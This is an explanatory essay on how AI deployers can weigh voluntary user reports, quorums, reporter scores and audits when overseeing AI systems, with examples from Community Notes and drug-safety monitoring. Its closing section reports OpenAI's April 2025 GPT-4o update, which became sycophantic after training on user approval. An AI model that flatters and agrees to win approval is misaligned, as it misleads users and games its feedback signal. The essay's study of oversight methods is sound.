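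An attentive overseer may still lack the competence to check the system. If a hospital buys an AI tool because it detects tumours that doctors cannot see, they cannot check its answers by looking at the same scan. The overseer may then serve mainly as a "liability sponge", somebody to blame. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The company reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide.

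People can also have formal authority but no real choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system left each person with six, four, two or one of the possible actions, always including the right one if there was one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with only one action available felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

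Participants with one action also made the best decisions, because the AI was always right and they had no other action to choose. They could have rejected the action, but did so in only about 3% of decisions. The participants were inexperienced volunteers with nothing real at stake, and the study measured how responsible they felt, which may not predict how carefully a professional would work. Still, an employee who can only approve an AI system's recommendation is in much the same position as the participants with one action.

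Companies may not notice the difference between giving someone a duty and making sure that person can carry it out. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked to prove they have human oversight often point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough. A chart can show who has the duty, but not whether that person has the time, knowledge or power to stop the system.

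Htin proposes putting more of the duty on companies. Deployers would have to train overseers on how the AI system fails and design the work so that overseers stay active, for instance by having a judge write down their reasoning before seeing the system's risk score. Developers would have to show that people can realistically oversee the systems they sell.

The overseer's own duty is easier to obey and to check if it sets specific tasks, such as testing the system every Monday, reading each serious report within an hour and suspending the system if a test fails. The deployer can check the logs to see whether the overseer did them. Nobody can reliably fulfil a duty to stay alert for eight hours, and it is hard to prove afterwards whether they did. The overseer could then use users' reports to decide where to look between tests, so catching a rare fault would not depend on one person watching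 the screen at the right moment.

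## How an AI deployer should weight voluntary signals

An overseer who decides where to look based on users' reports has to know how much weight to give each one. A single flag may justify ten minutes of a reviewer's time but fall far short of justifying a shutdown. The right response depends on how probable harm is given the flag, and on how bad each possible mistake would be.

### What one flag is worth

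In the earlier example, one in 10,000 of an AI system's outputs was harmful, and users flagged 30% of the harmful outputs and 0.1% of the harmless ones. A harmful output was therefore 300 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one. Multiplying the original odds of harm by this number, called the flag's likelihood ratio, gives the odds that a flagged output is harmful.

1. Before anyone flags the output, the odds of harm are 1 to 9,999.
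2. One flag raises them to 300 to 9,999, a probability of about 3%.
3. If another viewer independently flags the same output, the odds rise to 90,000 to 9,999, a probability of about 90%.

Usually only one person sees a particular chatbot answer, so the last step applies mainly to outputs that many people see, such as an AI-written summary above search results.

The jump to 90% shrinks quickly if people copy one another. If one viewer in 100 repeats an earlier flag without judging the output, two flags mean a 46% chance of harm. If one viewer in ten does so, the chance is 10%, and if everyone does, it stays at 3%.

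Organised flagging is worse, because a group can produce as many flags as it likes. If such groups target one harmless output in 10,000, they flag about as many harmless outputs as there are harmful ones. Unless the deployer can recognise a campaign, an output with fifty flags then has at most an even chance of being harmful, and so does one with a hundred.

Silence is weak evidence of safety. A viewer stays silent about 70% of harmful outputs and 99.9% of harmless ones, so each independent silent viewer multiplies the odds of harm by about 0.7. One silent viewer lowers the probability of harm only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 14,000, and ten would lower it to about 1 in 350,000. But if no user can recognise one in five harmful outputs, no amount of silence can bring the probability below 1 in 50,000.

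A deployer can also go wrong by counting other people's silence as evidence against a flag. If ten other viewers did not flag the output, the formula cuts the probability of harm from 3% to less than 0.1%. That is reasonable for an insult, which most people would notice, but a mistake for an invented drug interaction that only a pharmacist would question, because the other ten would have stayed silent whether or not the answer was dangerous.

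### When to act

A deployer loses C if it intervenes when nothing is wrong, and L if it does nothing when the harm is real. If p is the probability of harm, intervening has the lower expected loss when p is greater than C/(C + L).

1. The expected cost of intervening is (1 − p) × C, since the intervention is needless only if there is no harm.
2. The expected loss from doing nothing is p × L.
3. Intervening is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C.
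4. Rearranging gives p > C/(C + L).

L should count only the loss that the intervention would prevent, including harm to users and bystanders. A deployer that counts only its own losses will wait too long to intervene.

If a prompt response to a harmful fault would prevent $10,000 of damage, the deployer needs stronger evidence of a fault before responding when a needless response would cost more. "Throttling" a feature means limiting how many people can use it or how fast they can use it.

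| Response | Cost if nothing is wrong | Probability of harm needed | Justified by one flag (3%)? | Justified by two independent flags (90%)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the flag | Almost nothing | Almost zero | Yes | Yes |
| Have a person review the output | $20 | 0.2% | Yes | Yes |
| Throttle the feature | $1,000 | 9% | No | Yes |
| Switch off the feature | $10,000 | 50% | No | Yes |
| Shut down the whole system | $1 million | 99% | No | No |

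If the fault could do $10 million of damage, the threshold falls to 0.1% for switching off the feature and 9% for a full shutdown. One flag would then be enough to justify switching off the feature while somebody investigates. Where a shutdown could hurt people, as in a hospital that relies on the system, C is large too and the threshold rises again.

Deployers will rarely know these figures precisely, but even a large error often leaves the right choice unchanged. If the likelihood ratio were 150 instead of 300, one flag would mean a 1.5% chance of harm, and the right response in the table would still be a review. When there are more flags than staff can read, staff should start with those where the probability of harm multiplied by the preventable loss is highest.

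### Requiring several reports

A simple way to filter flags is to set a quorum, the minimum number of flags needed to trigger any action. Its effect depends heavily on how many people see each output. The figures in the table are for a hypothetical million outputs, 100 of them harmful, with ten people seeing each output and judging it independently.

| Flags required | Harmful outputs found | Harmless outputs flagged as well | Precision |
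|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | About 9,950 | 1% |
| 2 | 85 | About 45 | 65% |
| 3 | 62 | Fewer than 1 | Over 99% |

Requiring two flags seems well worth it here, since it removes nearly all the false alarms and loses only 12 of the real finds. But if only two people saw each output, the same rule would find 9 of the 100 harmful outputs. If only one person saw each output, as with most chatbot answers, the rule would find none unless the deployer first grouped reports of the same fault.

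Anyone with enough accounts can manipulate a quorum. TechRadar's *Facebook is using a reliability score to stamp out trolls* explains that sustained mass flagging could make a post less visible on Facebook regardless of its merits, even though fact-checkers were responding to the flags.

If reviewers wait for a quorum before looking at any flag, they will also miss every correct report made by only one person. A deployer can avoid this by requiring a quorum only for automatic responses, such as throttling, and starting a human review after a single flag, which the figures above justify.

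### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, lets users write short notes that add context to misleading posts and rate other users' notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. It selects notes based on who agrees as well as how many, favouring those that appeal to people with different views. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and reports a test on the platform, then called Twitter, in which people who saw the selected notes were significantly less likely to reshare the posts.

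The algorithm scores each rating 1, 0.5 or 0 and tries to explain it as a sum of four parts:

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general level of ratings, iᵤ is how generous the rater usually is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is. The last term measures how well the rater's viewpoint, fᵤ, matches the note's, fₙ. The algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. X publishes a note only if iₙ is at least 0.40 and the note does not lean too far to one side, among other conditions.

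Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain that estimating a note's score amounts to fitting a line through its ratings, with raters arranged by viewpoint. The slope shows how one-sided the support is, and the height of the line at the neutral point gives the helpfulness. Suppose 100 people on one side rate a note 1 and ten people on the other side rate it 0. The average rating is 0.91, but the line is at only 0.5 in the middle. Subtracting a general level of 0.17 leaves 0.33, so X would not publish the note. If both sides had given it 0.9 on average, it would have scored 0.73. (This ignores differences in raters' generosity and the adjustment for small numbers of ratings.)

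That adjustment works as a hidden quorum, because notes with fewer ratings need better ones. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) calculates that a note with k ratings has to beat the expected rating by an average of 0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k). The margin is 0.44 with 100 ratings and 0.76 with ten. Laprevotte reconstructed X's main scoring model and looked at 529,847 unpublished notes that met all its other conditions. A third of them would have been published if they had received more ratings of the same quality. Among those at least 180 days old, 44% received no ratings from qualified raters after their first day.

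X published about 11% of the 857,256 notes that people wrote between November 2025 and August 2026. Many of the others presumably deserved to go unpublished. But *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used simulated raters, so it could identify which notes were helpful, and found that the algorithm generally left more than 40% of those unpublished.

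Hostile raters can also block notes. In the same simulations, a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress nearly all of one side's helpful notes and almost none of the other's. Laprevotte estimates that one established account can suppress 24% of the notes it targets. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, found that coordinated accounts can also fake agreement between opposing sides. X now checks scores against ratings from randomly chosen contributors, requires at least four helpful ratings from each side, and looks for accounts that rate together suspiciously often.

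Rules that make it harder to suppress a note or report can also make it easier to promote one. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if its support is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of five notes X has already published. With this rule added to X's system, one account could suppress 6% of notes, down from 24%. But five accounts working together could get 18% of their chosen notes published, up from 4%. An AI deployer faces a similar trade-off when it decides how many objections should cancel a report.

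Agreement across a divide helps only if the algorithm has identified the divide that matters. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) warns that one scale of disagreement may not fit countries divided by ethnicity, religion, language and caste at once. Notes that satisfy majority groups could then appear over a minority's objections. For AI reports, the method suits contested judgements, such as whether an answer about an election is biased. It is a poor way to check a report about a drug interaction, which requires a pharmacist's training rather than agreement across political groups. The system would count a lone expert as one rater among many and wait for other raters, who might never respond.

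### Scoring reporters by their record

A deployer can also give more weight to people who have been right before. According to The Washington Post's *Facebook is rating the trustworthiness of its users to fight fake news* (2018), Facebook gave users a score from zero to one after some began reporting true stories as false. A manager said people did this because they disagreed with a story or wanted to hurt its publisher.

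*Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2017) gives a method for learning such scores. Its model describes each user by three numbers: how often they ignore a story, how often they flag a fake story they have considered, and how often they wrongly flag a genuine one. Each day an algorithm picks a few stories for an expert to check, then uses the results to update its estimates of the users who saw them. It picks some stories because they are probably fake and spreading fast, and others because checking them will reveal the most about which users are reliable.

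In the model, ignoring most stories does not weaken a user's flags as evidence, because the user ignores fake and genuine stories equally often. Suppose someone considers one story in ten and, of those, flags 90% of the fakes and 1% of the genuine ones. Their flag has a likelihood ratio of 90, the same as if they considered every story. Their silence has a ratio of about 0.91, so it is almost no evidence that a story is genuine.

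Flags from a user who is always wrong are still useful, because they suggest that a story is genuine. The method could therefore work even when most users were hostile, provided an independent expert supplied the correct answers.

Without independent answers to check raters against, their scores can become circular. Community Notes removes raters whose ratings match the system's own verdicts less than two-thirds of the time. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, this filter worked until about 12% of raters were consistently hostile. Above that share, hostile raters could shift the verdicts, so the filter no longer removed them.

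A patient attacker can also build a good record on easy cases and then use it for one false report, or abandon a bad record by opening a new account. Facebook hid users' scores from them, which TechRadar suggests was a precaution. Hiding scores makes them harder to game, but it also prevents reporters from challenging wrong scores.

Scoring reporters can also lead deployers to ignore the one person who is right. If reviewers cannot confirm a pharmacist's warnings, the pharmacist will get a low score, and reviewers may not read the next warning. Deployers can also judge people too soon. In the running example, flags are right about 3% of the time, so an average user has a 74% chance of being wrong ten times in a row. Blocking everyone after ten failed reports would exclude most of the people who supply useful reports.

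Scores are therefore better for ordering a queue of reports than for deciding whom to ignore. Newcomers could start with an average score, and reviewers could check a random share of reports from low-scoring users to give them a chance to recover. Most users will never file enough reports for a reliable score. Tschiatschek and colleagues cite research at LinkedIn that found few users had a lasting skill at spotting fake accounts.

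### Comparing reported with expected frequencies

Drug regulators have long had to learn about adverse reactions from voluntary reports, though most reactions are never reported. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate that doctors and patients report only 5% to 10% of them. Even severe reactions often go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 cases reached the national monitoring programme.

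Regulators can still find dangerous drugs by comparing proportions. Suppose a new drug has 200 reports, 20 of them about liver damage, while all other drugs together have 100,000 reports, 1,000 of them about liver damage. The share is 10% for the new drug and 1% for the rest, a ratio of 10. If people report only one reaction in twenty, whatever the drug or reaction, the shares and their ratio stay the same. A common rule of thumb requires a ratio of at least 2, based on at least three reports.

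An AI deployer could compare model versions by the mix of complaints each one receives. If complaints about dangerous medical advice rise from 1% of reports to 5% after an update, staff should investigate, even though they don't know what share of users complain.

The comparison fails when the willingness to report changes for one drug or reaction but not others. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* lists several possible causes, including media attention, new legal requirements and a drug's novelty. A newspaper story about one chatbot's medical errors could double complaints about them without any change in the model. A surge in other complaints can also hide a problem. If 50 of 1,000 reports concern medical advice and an outage then produces 4,000 complaints about slow replies, the medical share drops from 5% to 1%.

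Someone could create or bury a signal by filing many reports in a chosen category. A single report, however accurate, barely changes the statistics. Staff should read reports of serious harm individually as well as counting them.

### Alarm fatigue and deadlines

All these methods work only if the receiver is paying attention. People who get too many alarms begin to ignore them, which safety researchers call alarm fatigue. The US Food and Drug Administration recorded 566 deaths from ignored medical alarms between 2005 and 2008. In 2009, a Washington Metro train hit a stopped train that a faulty track circuit had failed to detect. The control system had been producing about 8,000 track-circuit alerts a week, and federal investigators concluded that this would have thoroughly desensitised the dispatchers.

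A deployer can easily encourage such fatigue by judging reviewers on their overall accuracy. In the running example, a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 97% of the time. Managers should instead measure what share of the harmful outputs in the queue a reviewer recognises. Users flagged only 30 of the 100 harmful outputs, so if tired reviewers recognise only half of those, the system finds 15.

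Deadlines make it harder for a receiver to leave reports unanswered. In its *Community Notes PAO*, for instance, Meta committed to responding publicly to the Oversight Board's recommendations within 60 days. That suits a policy question but is far too long when an AI agent is leaking files. Urgent reports need a deadline of minutes, and the agent should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges them, just as a train brakes when its driver doesn't answer an alarm.

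Staff can meet a deadline by closing reports without reading them, so somebody has to check a sample of closed cases. A deadline also can't make up for having too few staff. If ten reports arrive each day and staff can handle eight, the backlog after 60 days is 120 reports, or 15 days' work. The deployer then has to hire reviewers, merge duplicates or accept longer waits for minor faults.

### Estimating what nobody reported

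A deployer needs to know roughly what share of harmful outputs users flag before it can weight the flags, and it can't learn this from the flags alone. The most direct way to find out is to read a random sample of unflagged outputs, but in the running example reviewers would have to read about 43,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one harmful output.

A small audit with a clean result can therefore be misleading. If reviewers read 1,000 random outputs and find no harm, there could still be about 3,000 harmful outputs in a million, compared with 70 in the example.

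Auditors can do better by reading more outputs from the areas where they expect harm. Suppose medical conversations make up 1% of unflagged outputs but contain half of the harmful ones. About one in 285 of these conversations would then be harmful, and reading about 860 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful conversation. The auditors should still read some outputs from other areas, since they may be wrong about where the harm is.

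A deployer can measure how well reviewers catch harmful outputs by planting test cases in their queue. If it plants 200 known harmful outputs and reviewers catch 150, their detection rate is about 75%, with a margin of error of six percentage points. If users flag 30% of harmful outputs, flagging and review together catch about 22%. But the test cases can cover only harms their writers have thought of, and reviewers may learn to recognise the tests.

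Users are harder to test, because a company should not show them dangerous advice to see who complains. Drug researchers use a gentler method. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses of two eye medicines with the reactions an active study found. A chatbot company could similarly ask a random sample of users whether an answer had caused a problem. If the survey found ten problems per 10,000 conversations and the report button produced one, users would be reporting about a tenth of the problems they notice. Neither figure would include harms that users do not notice.

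### What existing records can prove

A company's own records can sometimes show, without an audit, that it has missed a target. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (November 2026), Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, who all work at Meta, set out how this would work for content moderation. The paper is theoretical and uses no data from a real platform.

If a user reports a post that an automated system left up, and the company agrees that it broke the rules all along, the system missed a violation. The number of confirmed reports is therefore a minimum for the number of misses, however few violations users report. Likewise, the number of successful appeals is a minimum for the number of wrongful removals.

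Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a platform that makes a million removals and promises that no more than 3% will be wrong. If it reverses 47,000 of them on appeal, at least 4.7% were wrong by its own standard. Some reversals may have been made out of goodwill or because of new evidence, but the platform kept its promise only if that is true of more than 36% of them.

An AI deployer could do the same with a filter that is supposed to block 95% of harmful outputs. If the filter correctly blocked 1,000 and staff confirmed another 100 that users reported, it caught at most 1,000 out of 1,100, or 91%. Any unreported misses would lower that figure, so the filter missed its target even if few users report what they see. The calculation holds only if the 1,000 include every harmful output the filter blocked, and if staff judged blocked and reported outputs by the same standard.

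If users had reported only ten confirmed misses, that wouldn't prove the filter was excellent, because users might have noticed other misses and not reported them. The company can also make its figures look better by confirming fewer reports or granting fewer appeals, so it should explain a fall in either. It also has to set its target in advance. Agarwal and colleagues point out that EU law makes platforms publish indicators of accuracy but does not require them to commit to a target.

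Capture–recapture estimates the total number of misses from the overlap between two sources. If an audit finds 50 harmful outputs, users find 60, and 30 are on both lists, the formula gives 50 × 60/30, or 100 in all. This assumes that the two sources find things independently, but obvious errors tend to end up on both lists and subtle ones on neither, so the true total could be much higher. Agarwal and colleagues consider the method too unstable to be useful for content moderation.

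### How OpenAI weighted its users' approval

The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 shows what can happen when a company gives user feedback too much weight. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

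OpenAI had a chance to catch the problem before the release. It tried the new model on a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Its standard evaluations also looked good, though none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company chose the users' approval over the testers' vague unease and released the update.

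The users' approval was poor evidence about whether the update was sycophantic, because people tend to like flattery. Suppose a sycophantic update would do well in user tests 90% of the time and a sound one 60% of the time. A good result would then be 1.5 times as likely with a sycophantic update, so it should have made OpenAI slightly more worried. Suppose also that the testers' unease was three times as likely with a sycophantic update as with a sound one. If one update in ten is sycophantic, the two signals together raise the probability of sycophancy from 10% to about 33%.

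If releasing a harmful update is ten times as bad as delaying a harmless one, a deployer should delay when the probability of harm is above 1/11, or about 9%. On these invented but plausible figures, OpenAI should have waited. A few experts who could not say exactly what was wrong gave it better evidence than a much larger group of satisfied users.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage until it could withdraw the update. The company has since committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and user tests look good.

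It also plans to let interested users try some updates early and comment on them directly. These volunteers may notice faults that thumbs-up ratings would not reveal. But people who sign up to criticise a new model are probably less easily flattered than the average user, so their silence would be weak evidence that an update is safe for everyone else.
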